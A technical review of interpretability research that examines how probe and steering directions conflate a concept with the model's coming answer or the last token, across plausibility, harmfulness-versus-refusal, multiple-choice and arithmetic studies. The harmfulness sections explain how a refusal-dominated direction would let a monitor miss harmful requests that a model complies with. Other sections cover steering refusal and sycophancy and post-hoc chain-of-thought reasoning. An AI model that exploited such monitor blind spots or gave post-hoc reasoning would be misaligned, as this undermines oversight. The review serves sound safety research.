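People often disagree about which category an event belongs to, and Lepori and colleagues tested whether the directions predict this disagreement. They scored each sentence on three directions, fitted a model to predict from these scores how many people would choose each category, and tested it on sentences left out of the fit. Its predictions were generally closer to people's responses than predictions from sentence probability or the other controls.

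Some of the examples are difficult to explain by the type of word at the end. All the participants said that someone could stay awake for 5 hours, 53 per cent said 5 days was possible, and 5 per cent said 5 years was. The fitted model using directions from Gemma-2-9B predicted 94, 67 and 25 per cent. The version based on sentence probability predicted 59, 63 and 60 per cent, so it hardly distinguished them. "Hours", "days" and "years" are common nouns of the same type, and the difference comes from what they mean after "stay awake for 5". This is good evidence that the activations reflect how the ending combines with the rest of the sentence. However, the paper presents these as illustrative examples, and "years" might also score lower than "hours" in other sentences.

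The evidence is weaker for the direction between impossible and inconceivable events. Lepori and colleagues compared its scores with people's ratings of 2,000 varied sentences and found that it tracked how easy a sentence is to picture and how much it brings physical objects and places to mind. They suggest that imagination may separate the two categories. But the direction came from subtracting sentences that end in words like "sigh" from sentences that end in words like "leaf". A direction for concrete nouns would show the same correlations, since sentences about leaves are easier to picture than sentences about sighs. This is also the only direction the other data sets could not test.

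### Steering

Lepori and colleagues tested whether the directions affect what a model writes by steering Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-3B while the models completed 30 new openings. They added a direction, multiplied by 5, at every token and used the unsteered model to measure the surprisal of the new text. Surprisal was lowest without steering, higher with the direction for improbable events, higher still with the one for impossible events, and highest with the one for inconceivable events.

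The directions clearly affect the output, but surprisal is a poor way to tell whether they make events less plausible. A direction that made the model choose unexpected words would give the same result. Any large enough disturbance might too, and the experiment compares steering only with no steering, not with a random direction of the same size. The paper also doesn't mention scaling the directions to a common length. If the inconceivable direction was the longest, it would disturb the model most, which could explain part of the order.

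The completions themselves are more informative. Given the prompt "Someone fed the child with a", Gemma-2-2B normally produced a spoon or a bottle of milk. Steered towards the impossible, it produced a song, a video game and a snake, which is at least partly what a plausibility direction should do. Steered towards the inconceivable, it produced "smile", both here and as something to fix a car with, and Llama-3.2-3B produced "smile" as a treatment for a wound. A smile is similar to the sighs, giggles and yawns in the original materials, so the inconceivable direction seems to push the model at least partly towards the kind of noun that ended the sentences it came from. Other completions hardly changed. Steered towards the inconceivable, Llama-3.2-3B still completed a sentence about hitting a ball with a bat or a club.

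### Plausibility or the fit of the last word

The unexpectedness of the last word could still explain the steering results, and noun type could explain much of the inconceivable direction. The most serious alternative explanation for the larger models' success on the other data sets is that the directions reflect how well the closing words fit what comes before them. "Fire" fits poorly after "chilled a drink using", and "microscope" fits poorly with something that funds research. This would explain the correct answers on the microscope pairs, which relatedness and probability do not.

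How well the last word fits its verb is closely related to plausibility, and in these materials it may be most of what makes an event plausible. Brown University quotes Lepori as saying that the results are some evidence that models encode "something like the causal constraints of the real world", and judging this fit does require some information about fire and drinks. But an event can be impossible even when the last word fits the verb, as in "Someone with no mouth whistled a tune". This sentence should score low on a direction for plausibility but need not score low on a direction for fit. Some words might instead score low whatever precedes them, so the comparison needs a crossed design, in which every context appears with every ending.

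## Harmful requests read before and after the chat template

When the property under study is harmfulness, the main alternative explanation for a difference in activations is the model's upcoming answer, whereas for the plausibility sentences it was the ending. Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests and comply with harmless ones, so harmfulness and refusal nearly always occur together. In a well-trained model, a difference-in-means direction for harmfulness therefore includes almost the whole effect of the coming refusal.

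A monitor is most useful when a model is about to comply with a harmful request. If the monitor used a direction that mainly reflected refusal, it would score such a request as harmless.

### A direction taken from the template tokens

The usual way of computing these directions comes from Arditi, Obeso and colleagues' *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024). They studied 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they took 128 harmful instructions from existing safety test sets and 128 harmless ones from Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions. They computed a difference-in-means direction at every layer and every template token after the instruction, then kept the one that best controlled whether the model refused.

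Adding this direction made models refuse harmless requests. With the direction added, Gemma 7B refused to list three physical benefits of yoga, on the grounds that yoga "can be dangerous and potentially harmful". The direction may have made the model treat yoga as harmful, or it may have started a refusal that the model then justified in the usual way. Counting refusals can't show which happened.

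Arditi and colleagues chose the template tokens to study how the model forms its response. Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025) used the last five template tokens in *COSMIC*, a method for choosing such directions automatically, and noted that an earlier method had used only the final one. They write that activations at these tokens capture less of the concepts in the request and match the computation that prepares the first token of the reply.

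This is a good reason to read the template tokens when studying refusal, but it makes them a poor place to look for harmfulness separately from refusal. The way Arditi and colleagues selected the direction adds to the problem. According to Siu and colleagues, they scored each candidate by its effect on how strongly the model predicted a typical refusal opening, such as "I" or "As", as its first token. The selection therefore favored directions closely tied to the model's answer. This suited the original study, which set out to find a direction for refusal and called it one. The confound arises when other researchers use the same direction to measure harmfulness.

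### Two tokens that follow the whole request

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, point out that researchers often use refusal as a proxy for harmfulness without checking that models treat the two as the same thing. The paper compares activations at the last token of the user's instruction with those at the last token of the whole prompt, which ends the chat template and comes right before the reply.

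The last token of the instruction and the last token of the chat template can both attend to the entire instruction, and the template adds the same tokens to every prompt. If the activations group requests differently at the two positions, the reason can't be that one position has access to more of the request. Zhao and colleagues suspected that models form the refusal at the template tokens. If so, activations at the instruction's last token might reflect harmfulness with less influence from whether the model will refuse.

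### Using discordant cases

To test this, they sorted requests by whether they were harmful and whether the model refused them. Most requests are either harmful and refused or harmless and accepted. Comparing these two groups can't separate harmfulness from refusal, so the test depends on the discordant cases, which are the harmful requests that the model accepts and the harmless ones that it refuses.

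Let m₁ be the mean activation of the refused harmful requests at some layer and token, and m₀ the mean activation of the accepted harmless ones. A discordant request with activation h then gets the score

s(h) = cos(h, m₁) − cos(h, m₀).

A positive score places the request nearer the refused harmful group, and a negative score places it nearer the accepted harmless group. For example, an overcautious model might refuse to explain how to kill a frozen computer process. If this request had a cosine similarity of 0.62 with m₁ and 0.70 with m₀, it would score −0.08 and fall on the harmless side, even though the model refuses it.

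The test needs both kinds of discordant case because either kind alone can mislead. If a token's activations reflected only alarming words such as "kill", both kinds might fall near the refused harmful group, and a researcher who looked only at accepted harmful requests would wrongly conclude that the token represents harmfulness.

| Accepted harmful requests fall nearer to | Refused harmless requests fall nearer to | Likely basis of the grouping |
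|---|---|---|
| Refused harmful | Accepted harmless | Harmfulness, or something that goes with it |
| Accepted harmless | Refused harmful | Refusal, or the model's own misjudgment |
| Refused harmful | Refused harmful | Something else, such as alarming words |
| Accepted harmless | Accepted harmless | Something else, such as mild wording |

Zhao and colleagues studied chat models from the Qwen2, Llama2 and Llama3 families. At the instruction's last token, activations for accepted harmful requests tended to be closer to those for refused harmful requests than to those for accepted harmless ones. Activations for refused harmless requests tended to be closer to those for accepted harmless requests. Both results were reversed at the prompt's last token. The earlier formula for misranked discordant cases predicts this reversal when the answer has a larger effect than harmfulness.

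Zhao and colleagues also checked nearby tokens. In Llama2, these were all the template tokens after the instruction and the instruction's last three tokens. When they averaged over the middle layers, they found that the instruction's last token was the only position where, in every model, both kinds of discordant case fell on the side that matched their harmfulness. Their plots show where each group lies but not what share of individual requests falls on each side.

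Discordant requests are unusual, which could bias the test. A harmful request that a model accepts is probably milder or more innocently worded than most, and a harmless request that it refuses probably sounds worse than most. Both tendencies would push the discordant cases towards the group that matches the model's answer. They could explain part of the result at the end of the prompt, but they make the result at the end of the instruction stronger evidence. They can't easily explain why the same requests switch groups between the two tokens.

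Zhao and colleagues themselves raise the more serious objection that a model might accept a harmful request because it has misjudged the request as harmless. The activations at the prompt's last token would then still be grouped by the model's judgment of harmfulness, which is mistaken in these cases. The activations at the instruction's last token count against this, since they put the request on the correct side, but the model could revise its judgment over the template tokens. Discordant cases separate the answer from the researcher's label, but not necessarily from the model's judgment.

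### The reply inversion test

Zhao and colleagues therefore turned to steering. They computed a difference-in-means direction for harmfulness at the instruction's last token and compared it with a refusal direction from the prompt's last token. In slides for NeurIPS, they reported a cosine of only about 0.1 between the two in Llama2, an angle of about 84 degrees. The directions are clearly different, but this doesn't show that either one represents harmfulness. A direction that reflected only the instruction's closing word could also be nearly perpendicular to the refusal direction.

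Adding either direction made the models refuse harmless requests. This is expected if a model refuses because it judges a request harmful, so the refusals don't distinguish the two directions. The reply inversion test changes the task so that judging a request harmful and starting a refusal should lead to different words.

The test places the request inside a question about harm. For example, the researchers tell the model that a user wants to make a cake, and ask it to answer "Certainly" if this could cause harm and "No" otherwise. Without steering, the model should answer "No". The researchers then add one of the directions and check whether the answer changes. If the direction makes the model treat the request as more harmful, the answer should become "Certainly". If it only makes refusal wording more likely, the answer should stay "No".

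They also run the test on harmful requests, where the unsteered answer should be "Certainly". Here they subtract the harmfulness direction, which should change the answer to "No" if the direction represents harmfulness. They still add the refusal direction, and the slides list "No" as the answer in that case too.

| Request in the question | Without steering | Harmfulness direction | Refusal direction |
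|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | No | Certainly (added) | No (added) |
| Harmful | Certainly | No (subtracted) | No (added) |

Zhao and colleagues found that adding the harmfulness direction changed the model's answer for harmless requests from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left the answer as "No".

There is strong evidence that the harmfulness direction doesn't just encode particular output words. Adding it to an ordinary request produces a refusal, while adding it to the question produces "Certainly", nearly the opposite of how a refusal begins. A direction that encoded only the coming word would be unlikely to do both. A direction for something closely tied to harmfulness, such as violent or criminal subject matter, could still do both. Adding random directions of the same length would test whether any large disturbance also changes the answer.

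The result for the refusal direction is weaker evidence when the request is harmless, because an unchanged "No" could mean that the steering did nothing. Harmful requests are more useful because a direction that raised the model's estimate of harm should leave "Certainly" unchanged, so a change to "No" suggests that the direction affects the wording of the reply.

### Whether "No" is a refusal

A reader of the study objected to how it uses the word "refusal". In the ordinary steering experiment, the refusal rate is the share of replies that contain standard refusal phrases such as "Sorry". In the reply inversion test, it appeared to be the share of "No" answers. But a model that answers "No" when asked whether a cake could cause harm has answered the question rather than refused it. The reader argued that if the refusal direction mostly produces "No" here, it hasn't caused a real refusal,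 which might undermine the claim that it controls refusal at all.

The researchers confirmed that the refusal rate in this test is the rate of "No" answers. They said the name "refusal direction" describes the direction's effect, which is to make the model produce words that mean refusal in the given context. They accepted that this may be shallower than a decision to decline. They expected that if the prompt did not require "No" or "Certainly", the model would sometimes decline to answer and sometimes write something like "No".

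The objection is right about the label, and it limits what the experiment can show about refusal. It does less damage to the conclusion about harmfulness, because the refusal direction concerns the model's output and not the request, whether it represents a decision to decline or only a tendency towards negative words. Both count as the answer for the token-position confound. The reply does suggest that a direction read at the end of a prompt may be tied more to the wording of the answer than to any decision behind it, so a researcher who studies refusal itself faces a similar problem there.

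### The token that ends the instruction

Reading activations at the instruction's last token reduces the influence of the coming answer, but that token differs between requests. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) measured how much this difference matters across 75 separate pretraining runs of a model with 1 billion parameters. There were three runs on each of 25 collections of training data, all followed by the same safety training. Following Zhao's choice of token, they computed a harm direction for each run at the instruction's last token, using 256 harmful and 256 harmless instructions.

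They then scored test prompts on this direction and calculated how much of the variation in the scores depended on which token ended the instruction. The measure is

η² = Σₖ nₖ (mₖ − m)² / Σᵢ (sᵢ − m)²,

where sᵢ is the score of prompt i, m is the mean of all the scores, and mₖ is the mean score of the nₖ prompts that end in token k. For example, suppose two prompts that end in a full stop score 1.0 and 1.2, and two that end in "it" score 3.0 and 3.2. The group means are 1.1 and 3.1, the overall mean is 2.1, and η² is 4/4.04, or about 0.99. Almost all the variation is between the two endings.

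η² was between 0.97 and 0.99 in 71 of the 75 runs and between 0.03 and 0.05 in the other four. Having many different final tokens can inflate η², because a token that ends only one prompt always accounts for that prompt's score perfectly. The four low values show that this did not cause the high ones, since it would have raised η² in every run.

The high values may reflect how the instructions end. Chang and colleagues found that 84 per cent of the harmful instructions ended in a word, against 19 per cent of the harmless ones. Labelling instructions that end in a word as harmful and the rest as harmless would therefore be right more than 80 per cent of the time. If A in the earlier formula records whether the instruction ends in a word, the bracket is 0.84 − 0.19 = 0.65, so the direction contains about two-thirds of whatever effect such an ending has. That effect can be large, as it can at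 any last word.

Other studies probably have the same imbalance. The harmful instructions came from three of the four collections that Arditi and colleagues used, and the harmless ones came from Alpaca in both studies. Siu and colleagues drew on these collections too. The imbalance probably affects the Arditi and Siu studies less, because they read activations at the template tokens, which are the same in every prompt.

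### Answers and endings

The measurement suggests another explanation for the grouping at the instruction's last token in Zhao's study. Suppose harmful requests usually end in a word and harmless ones in a punctuation mark, whether or not the model refuses them. Accepted harmful requests would then fall near refused harmful ones, and refused harmless requests near accepted harmless ones, because the requests in each group end the same way. Zhao and colleagues attributed this pattern to harmfulness. The ending might also explain why the pattern appeared at only one token. Their discordant cases separate harmfulness from the model's answer, but not from how the request ends.

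Whether this happened depends on how the instructions in their data end. The reply inversion test is evidence that it is not the whole explanation, since there is no obvious reason a direction that only distinguished words from punctuation would change "No" to "Certainly". But a direction can contain both effects, with the part related to harmfulness changing the answer and the part related to the ending accounting for much of the grouping. The steering result is therefore stronger evidence that models represent harmfulness than that the direction is a good measure of it.

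To remove the effect of the last token, Chang and colleagues also subtracted from each score the average for prompts with the same last token. They then compared the remaining scores between models from different pretraining runs. For the 21 data collections in which the last token had dominated every run, these scores still had an average correlation of 0.74 between runs, after a correction for measurement noise. So the small remainder is not just noise. It could reflect harmfulness or anything else that separately trained models represent in similar ways, such as topic.

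At the prompt's last token, after the chat template, the request's closing token still accounted for 19 to 57 per cent of the variation in scores along the refusal direction. This is substantial, though much less than at the instruction's last token. Some of this variation may be legitimate, since requests that end differently may also differ in how likely the model is to refuse them.

Discordant cases can help separate the effect of harmfulness from that of the instruction's ending, as well as from that of the answer. If 84 per cent of the 256 harmful instructions and 19 per cent of the 256 harmless ones end in a word, then about 40 harmful instructions do not and about 50 harmless ones do. A direction that reflects harmfulness should still score those 40 harmful instructions above those 50 harmless ones, while a direction that mostly reflects the ending should score them below.

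## Multiple-choice answers present before the model replies

Researchers have more control over the answer with multiple-choice questions than with harmful requests, because they can choose which letter stands for which option. If "plausible" is option A in half the questions and option B in the other half, the answer letter no longer confounds a comparison of plausible and implausible items. The model's choice between "plausible" and "implausible" still does, and that choice can be present in the activations well before the model answers.

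### The answer before the reasoning

Models often write out their reasoning, called chain of thought, before they answer. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) tested whether the answer is already present before that reasoning begins. They gave five chat models four kinds of yes-or-no question: whether a sentence contains an anachronism, whether a conclusion follows from some premises, whether an action is socially acceptable, and whether a statement about sports is plausible.

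Each prompt listed "yes" and "no" as options A and B in random order and ended with "Let's think step by step:". Cox and colleagues recorded the activation at the final colon for 500 questions, sorted the questions by the answer the model went on to give, and computed a difference-in-means direction for "yes" minus "no". Sorting by meaning and randomising the order keeps the direction from simply reflecting the letter. They then used it to predict the model's answers to 500 new questions, with these AUROCs:

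| Task | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B | Qwen 2.5 1.5B | Qwen 2.5 3B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anachronisms | 0.997 | 0.999 | 0.988 | 0.996 | 1.000 |
| Social acceptability | 0.996 | 0.996 | 0.993 | 0.998 | 0.998 |
| Sports plausibility | 0.924 | 0.956 | 0.808 | 0.903 | 0.961 |
| Logical deduction | 0.688 | 0.878 | 0.707 | 0.690 | 0.778 |

Cox and colleagues suggest that the probes score lower on logic because models work out those answers while they write. This can only be part of the explanation, because writing out the reasoning raised the models' accuracy by about 10 points on average for logic and by about 9 points for sports, where the probes did much better.

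The direction seems to follow the model's answer even when that answer is wrong. Qwen 2.5 1.5B got 67 per cent of the anachronism questions right, yet the direction separated its "yes" and "no" answers with an AUROC of 0.988. If the direction tracked the correct answer instead, and the model's errors were split evenly between "yes" and "no", the AUROC would be about 0.67. Some of the errors may be replies that the researchers could not parse, but such replies would have to make up nearly all the errors to explain the gap.

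It is harder to tell whether the direction reflects the coming answer or the model's own judgment, which may be mistaken. For the sports questions, "yes" means plausible, so the direction for "yes" also tracks what the model judges plausible. Cox and colleagues think the directions reflect concepts such as plausibility, which then determine the answer. As evidence, they applied the models' output matrices to the directions and found related words, such as "impossible" for anachronisms. But the lists for Gemma 2 2B are mostly unrelated words, including "amsmath", a typesetting package. A researcher looking for plausibility at that colon would compute nearly the same direction and face the same ambiguity.

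### Steering the answer

To test whether the probe directions affect the answer, Cox and colleagues added them at every token after the prompt, at increasing strengths, on questions the model had answered correctly. For comparison, they added random directions of the same length at right angles to the probe direction. This baseline matters because a large disturbance could reduce the model to guessing, and it would then change its answer half the time.

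The random directions levelled off at a flip rate of around 50 per cent. The probe directions changed the answer more often for every model and task, and the gap was widest for the 7- and 9-billion-parameter models, whose answers the random directions changed less often. Cox and colleagues give the individual rates only in charts, but their conference abstract, *Decoding Answers Before Chain-of-Thought*, reports a flip rate of over 50 per cent for the probe directions. That figure means little without the random-direction baseline. If anything, the baseline makes the probe directions look less effective than they are, because it included questions the model had got wrong, and those answers may be easier to change.

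The steering also covered the tokens where the model states its answer, so some of the effect may come from those tokens rather than from an earlier commitment. Cox and colleagues argue that the direction does more than bias the final words, because some steered models invented facts to support the new answer, such as that Lionel Messi is a basketball player. But when another model judged a sample of 200 steered replies that had switched to the wrong answer, it found only 47 with false premises that supported the conclusion. In 108, it found both a false premise and a conclusion that didn't follow.

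The results may not hold for models trained to reason at length. In GPT-OSS-20B, the AUROC exceeded 0.9 only for anachronisms, and steering changed the answers barely more than the random directions did.

### From an option to its letter

To reply with a letter, a model must work out which option is right and which letter goes with it. Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026) found in *When Models Decide and When They Bind* that these two pieces of information become readable at different tokens. They studied Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B on 2,365 school science questions. Each prompt listed four options on separate lines and ended with "Answer: (".

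Wong and colleagues trained probes to predict the correct option from the activation at a single token, either the newline after the last option or one of the tokens in "Answer: (". In these prompts the first option is always A, the second B, and so on, so a probe can succeed by reading either the correct option's position in the list or its letter. To find out which, they shuffled the letters, left the options in the same order, and tested the probes without retraining them.

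At the newline after the last option, the middle-layer probes could still identify the winning option's position but not its new letter. Near the opening bracket, the late-layer probes could identify the new letter but no longer the position. Wong and colleagues conclude that the model first selects an option by its content and attaches the letter later. Two probes for "the correct option" can therefore measure different things at different tokens, even with the same labels and similar accuracy.

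What an activation at the last token reflects also depends on the layer. *Answer, Assemble, Ace* (Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) took questions that a model answered correctly, moved the right option to another letter, and patched the activation at the last token of the prompt from one version into the other, one layer at a time. On simple questions about colors, patching layer 24 of the 32 layers in Olmo 7B Instruct switched its answer, while patching earlier layers did not. When the options had unusual letters such as Q, Z, R and X, some models first favored A, B, C or D and switched to the letters in the prompt only in late layers, so a reading at the last token can reflect a letter that isn't among the options.

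Wong and colleagues also trained a probe at the newline after each option to predict whether that option was correct. It worked well from the middle layers onwards and transferred perfectly to color questions. Those questions contain their own answers, as in "This object is white. What color is this object?", so a probe that only detected repeated words would also succeed on them.

Activation patching shows more about what this newline holds. Suppose "(A) white" is correct in one prompt, and a second prompt swaps its letter with that of a wrong option, so the correct line becomes "(B) white". Wong and colleagues copied the activations at the newlines after these two options from the first prompt into the second. On a scale where 0 is none and 1 is all, this restored 1.02 of the lost score for "A" in Llama and 0.76 in Qwen. The content of each option was the same in both prompts, so the copied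 activations must have carried the letters as well.

Copying only the part of the activation that lies along the correctness probe restored almost nothing, −0.01 in Llama and 0.05 in Qwen. When Wong and colleagues instead matched the options by letter, so that the value from "(A) white" went to the wrong option now labelled A, copying restored 0.87 and 0.45. They take this as a sign that the correctness direction is tied to the letter. However, a direction that only marked an option as correct would give the same results. "White" is already marked as correct in both prompts, so copying its mark to the same option changes nothing. Moving the mark to the option now labelled A should make the model answer "A".

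The probes trained after all four options gave a different result. The winning option's position is readable at the newline after the last option, but patching along the probes' directions there had a negligible effect on the answer. Patching along them at the opening bracket had a large effect.

### Questions that come after the options

If the model's activations mark each option as correct or incorrect, the model might answer by finding the option marked correct and copying its letter. *"Correct Answer Features" Cannot Explain Multiple Choice Capabilities*, an online post, argues that this cannot be the whole explanation. Suppose a model has to say which of two hands wins at rock-paper-scissors. At the end of the first option, it can't yet have computed whether that hand wins, because that depends on the second hand. If the question comes after the options, the same problem affects all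 of them, because causal attention prevents their activations from depending on later tokens.

Some models nevertheless do well with the question at the end. Llama 3.1 70B Instruct answered 98.6 per cent of school science questions correctly when the question came first and 91.8 per cent when the options came first. In this model, and in two smaller ones tested on other tasks, the attention heads that contributed most directly to the right letter were nearly the same for both orders. This suggests that the models use a similar method whether or not they can mark the options as they read them.

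This comparison included only cases where a model was at least 90 per cent accurate in both orders, which favors models that don't need the marks. Some models may depend heavily on them, since Llama 3.1 8B fell from 91.6 to 55.2 per cent on one set of questions when the options came first. The same heads could also serve different functions in the two orders, or pass on marks that other parts of the model computed. The argument is strongest when limited to what a probe can show, because even a perfect correctness probe at the options would not establish that the model answers by reading that signal.

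### The text being judged and the reply

In *Instructions shape Production of Language, not Processing*, Waldis, Choshen and colleagues (2026) separated the tokens of a text ("sample tokens") from the tokens of the model's answer about it ("output tokens"). Their five tasks asked for a "yes" or "no" on grammar, stereotypes, consistent reasoning, world knowledge, or whether an assumption follows from a story. They averaged the activations within each group and trained linear probes to predict the correct judgment.

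They compared three kinds of prompt, with the instruction before the text, after it, or replaced by four worked examples. Probe accuracy varied by at most ±0.7 points at the sample tokens and ±2.2 points at the output tokens. At the output tokens, probe accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.62 with the model's own accuracy, compared with −0.15 at the sample tokens.

The link at the output tokens may be partly trivial. If the average includes the activation at the word "yes" or "no", a probe that only recognised the word would be as accurate as the model. This would also explain why the output probes agreed most with the model's replies in the early layers, where an activation depends mostly on the token itself.

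Waldis and colleagues then blocked all later tokens from attending to the instruction, and model accuracy fell by 58 points to about 8 per cent. Guessing between "yes" and "no" would give about 50 per cent, so the models must mostly have stopped giving either answer in the required form. Probe performance fell by only 0.8 points at the sample tokens and 3.0 at the output tokens. When they cut off only the sample tokens from the instruction, model accuracy fell by 4 points and probe performance at the sample tokens again fell by 0.8.

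The activations at the sample tokens therefore contain information relevant to the judgment even when they cannot depend on the question. A researcher who wants to study plausibility with less influence from the answer has good reason to read from them, but the texts themselves still differ. One world-knowledge item says that Ali is 35 years older than Wei and ends by calling Ali Wei's "parent" or "child", so the correct judgment still depends on the last word.

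### Steering vectors taken at an answer letter

One widely used method uses the activation at the answer letter. In *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) wrote two versions of each multiple-choice question, one ending in the letter of the option that shows a behavior and the other in the letter of the opposite option. They computed the difference in mean activation at the letter over hundreds of questions and used it as a steering vector.

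The vectors worked for several behaviors. In Llama 2 13B Chat, adding the vector raised the average probability of the answer that accepts correction from users from 0.57 to 0.83, and subtracting it lowered the probability to 0.45. The vector for sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear, had no clear effect on multiple-choice answers.

The two versions of a question differ only in their last token, which makes this setup the most exposed to the confound. Panickssery and colleagues noticed that the activations always separated by answer letter. They also looked for separation by behavior, which appeared about a third of the way through the layers, and took it as a sign that a set of questions captured the behavior.

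Balancing the letters removes their average effect from the vector. If A is the letter for the behavior in a share q of the questions, the unwanted term in the earlier formula for a difference in means becomes

(2q − 1) · (a_A − a_B),

where a_A and a_B are the effects of the two letters. If A always stands for the behavior, q is 1 and the vector contains the whole difference between the letters. With an even split, the difference cancels. Assigning the letters by coin toss gets close to this. With 290 questions, the number Panickssery and colleagues used for accepting correction, about 6 per cent of the letter difference would typically remain.

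*Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (Tan, Chanin and colleagues, 2024) balanced the letters in this way, and also "yes" and "no" where those were the options. It tested 40 sets of questions on Llama 2 7B Chat and Qwen 1.5 14B Chat. In several sets, the vector pushed the model the wrong way on almost half the questions. How well it worked on a question often depended on which letter or word stood for the behavior. One set on accepting correction was easier to steer when B stood for the behavior, and one on self-awareness was easier to steer when A did. Across sets, steering tended to work better towards "yes" than towards "no".

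Tan and colleagues found that the *change* caused by steering depends on the letter, whereas an ordinary preference for one letter affects the model's answers even without steering. Balancing the data doesn't prevent this dependence, because it only corrects the average that goes into the vector. The later layers still have to turn the vector into a letter, and may do so more easily for one letter than the other.

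In *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026) show what happens without balancing. They used judgments about whether a behavior is taboo, normal or expected in a given situation. For example, cooking food on a boat is taboo for the engineer and expected of the chef. They computed steering vectors at the last token of the prompt, with A always standing for taboo, B for normal and C for expected. They then kept the vectors fixed and changed what the letters stood for. The vector computed for "expected" should now favor whichever letter has that meaning, unless it represents the letter C, in which case it should still favor C.

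The vectors' effects mostly depended on the answers' letters rather than their meanings. With the original assignment of letters to meanings, steering shifted the gap between the log-probabilities of the two answers by 4.63, averaged over four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Under the five other assignments, the shift towards the original letter was between 3.00 and 4.13, and the shift towards the original meaning was between −0.97 and 2.18. The component of each vector along directions that change the model's preference between letters made up 15 per cent of the vector's squared length but produced 96 per cent of the letter effect.

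Gao and colleagues also computed vectors at the end of the situation, before the question and options. This cut the letter effect by 98 per cent, from 0.218 to 0.004 on a probability scale. But the effect on the intended meaning also fell, from 0.017 to 0.007, so reading earlier did not give a useful vector for the judgment.

The result did not hold in every case. Qwen2.5-7B followed the meaning more than the letter when the researchers also varied the symbols and the order of the options. On a different set of judgments, about whether actions are bad, OK or good, the average over the four models followed the meaning more than the letter under every new assignment. But most of the vectors for that set came from earlier layers, and on the first set the letter outweighed the meaning only in later layers.

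Open-ended questions avoid the answer letters and can give the opposite result. Gao and colleagues tested the published vectors from Panickssery's study on two Llama 2 models. The refusal vector had a large effect on A/B answers but did not increase refusals in free text. The sycophancy vector did not increase sycophantic choices between A and B, but it made free-text replies more sycophantic by about 1.1 points on a ten-point scale.

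*Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2025) compared seven ways of writing the prompts. All seven steered in the right direction on average but often had the opposite effect on individual questions. Steering worked better when the activations for a behavior and its opposite were further apart, and *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) confirms this across several model families. Separation may help predict whether a vector will work, but it can't show what the vector represents, because two sets of prompts that end in different answer letters would separate too.

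## Intermediate sums read where the answer begins

Cox and colleagues could often predict a model's yes-or-no answer before it began to reason. Other researchers have asked whether the results of intermediate steps can be predicted that early too. To solve "a = 1 + b, b = 3 + 2, a = ?", a model can first work out that b is 5, the *sub-answer*, and then that a is 6. If it writes out its reasoning, it may compute b while writing or have already computed it by the end of the question. The activations at the end of the question should help show which, but they also depend on the digits in the question and the upcoming answer, both of which are closely related to b.

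### Probing for the sub-answer

Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT*, trained linear probes to find when each value appears. The problems shared a format but varied in letters, digits and plus or minus signs. After three worked examples, the model copied out the equations, wrote "b = 5" and then worked out a. Kudo and colleagues trained a separate probe for every token, layer and variable on 10,000 problems and tested it on 2,000 others with different sums. They counted a value as computed from the first token at which any layer's probe was more than 90 per cent accurate.

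In Qwen2.5-7B, no probe on the question was more than 50.5 per cent accurate for b or 17.9 per cent for a. Once the model had started its chain of thought, the best probes reached at least 97 per cent for both. All nine models tested showed the same pattern. Before the chain, accuracy for b ranged from 28.9 to 67.4 per cent. Accuracy for a was exactly 17.8 per cent in five of the nine, which is probably the score for always guessing the most common digit.

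Kudo and colleagues also used activation patching, copying activations between problems one equation and four layers at a time. Copying from the chain of thought often changed the final answer, while copying from the question had little effect. They conclude that models compute sub-answers as they write, so the written steps faithfully describe the computation.

Yu (2024), in *Do LLMs Really Think Step-by-step In Implicit Reasoning?*, relied more heavily on failed probes. Qwen2.5-72B answered 65 per cent of five-step problems correctly without writing any steps, but probes at the last token of the prompt barely detected the middle steps. Yu inferred that the model mostly doesn't compute them and may rely on experience instead. By contrast, *Physics of Language Models* (2024) uses successful probes to conclude that, by the end of a maths problem, a model already encodes which quantities it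 will need.

Merin (2026) argues in *Copied, Mixed or Computed?* that it isn't safe to infer from a probe's failure that a value is absent, or from its success that the model has computed the value.

### A copied digit that probes miss

Merin started with a value that needs no computing, a digit in the question. Merin took 77 school maths problems from GSM8K, a standard collection, and made sets of ten copies that differed only in the last digit of one number. Any difference between the ten activations at the last token must come from that digit.

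A standard probe receives one prompt at a time and must identify the digit in kinds of question it was not trained on. Merin's minimal-pair probe uses the same classifier but first subtracts the mean activation of the ten copies of the question, one for each digit. Suppose the activation is roughly c + u, where c depends on the question and u on the digit. The mean is then c + ū, where ū is the average of u over the ten digits. Subtracting it leaves u − ū, which no longer depends on the question.

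The table gives accuracy at the last token, where guessing would score 10 per cent. The Ouro models are "looped", meaning they run the same layers up to four times.

| Model | Minimal-pair probe | Standard probe | Best single-prompt probe with more training questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ouro-1.4B | 92–97% | 15–23% | 36% (5,249 questions) |
| Ouro-2.6B | 79% on average | 14–17% | 31% (45,249 questions) |
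| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 88% on average | 12–14% | 19% (5,249 questions) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 85% on average | 13–27% | 52% (45,249 questions) |

The digit is clearly present, but a probe given one prompt at a time mostly fails to detect it. In Ouro-1.4B, the spread among the ten copies was only 5 to 7 per cent of the spread between questions, so differences between questions obscure the digit. More data helped only partly. The 52 per cent came from the last layer of Qwen2.5-7B, and no other layer tested in that model exceeded 29 per cent.

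This objection applies less directly to Kudo's and Yu's studies, because their problems all had the same format. On bare questions such as "What is 247 plus 580?", Merin's standard probe identified the digits with 96 to 100 per cent accuracy. But in Kudo's format, a standard probe at the last token of the question identified the first digit of b's equation (the 3 in "b = 3 + 2") only 59 per cent of the time, while minimal pairs identified it every time. A 90 per cent threshold at that token would miss the digit even though it is there.

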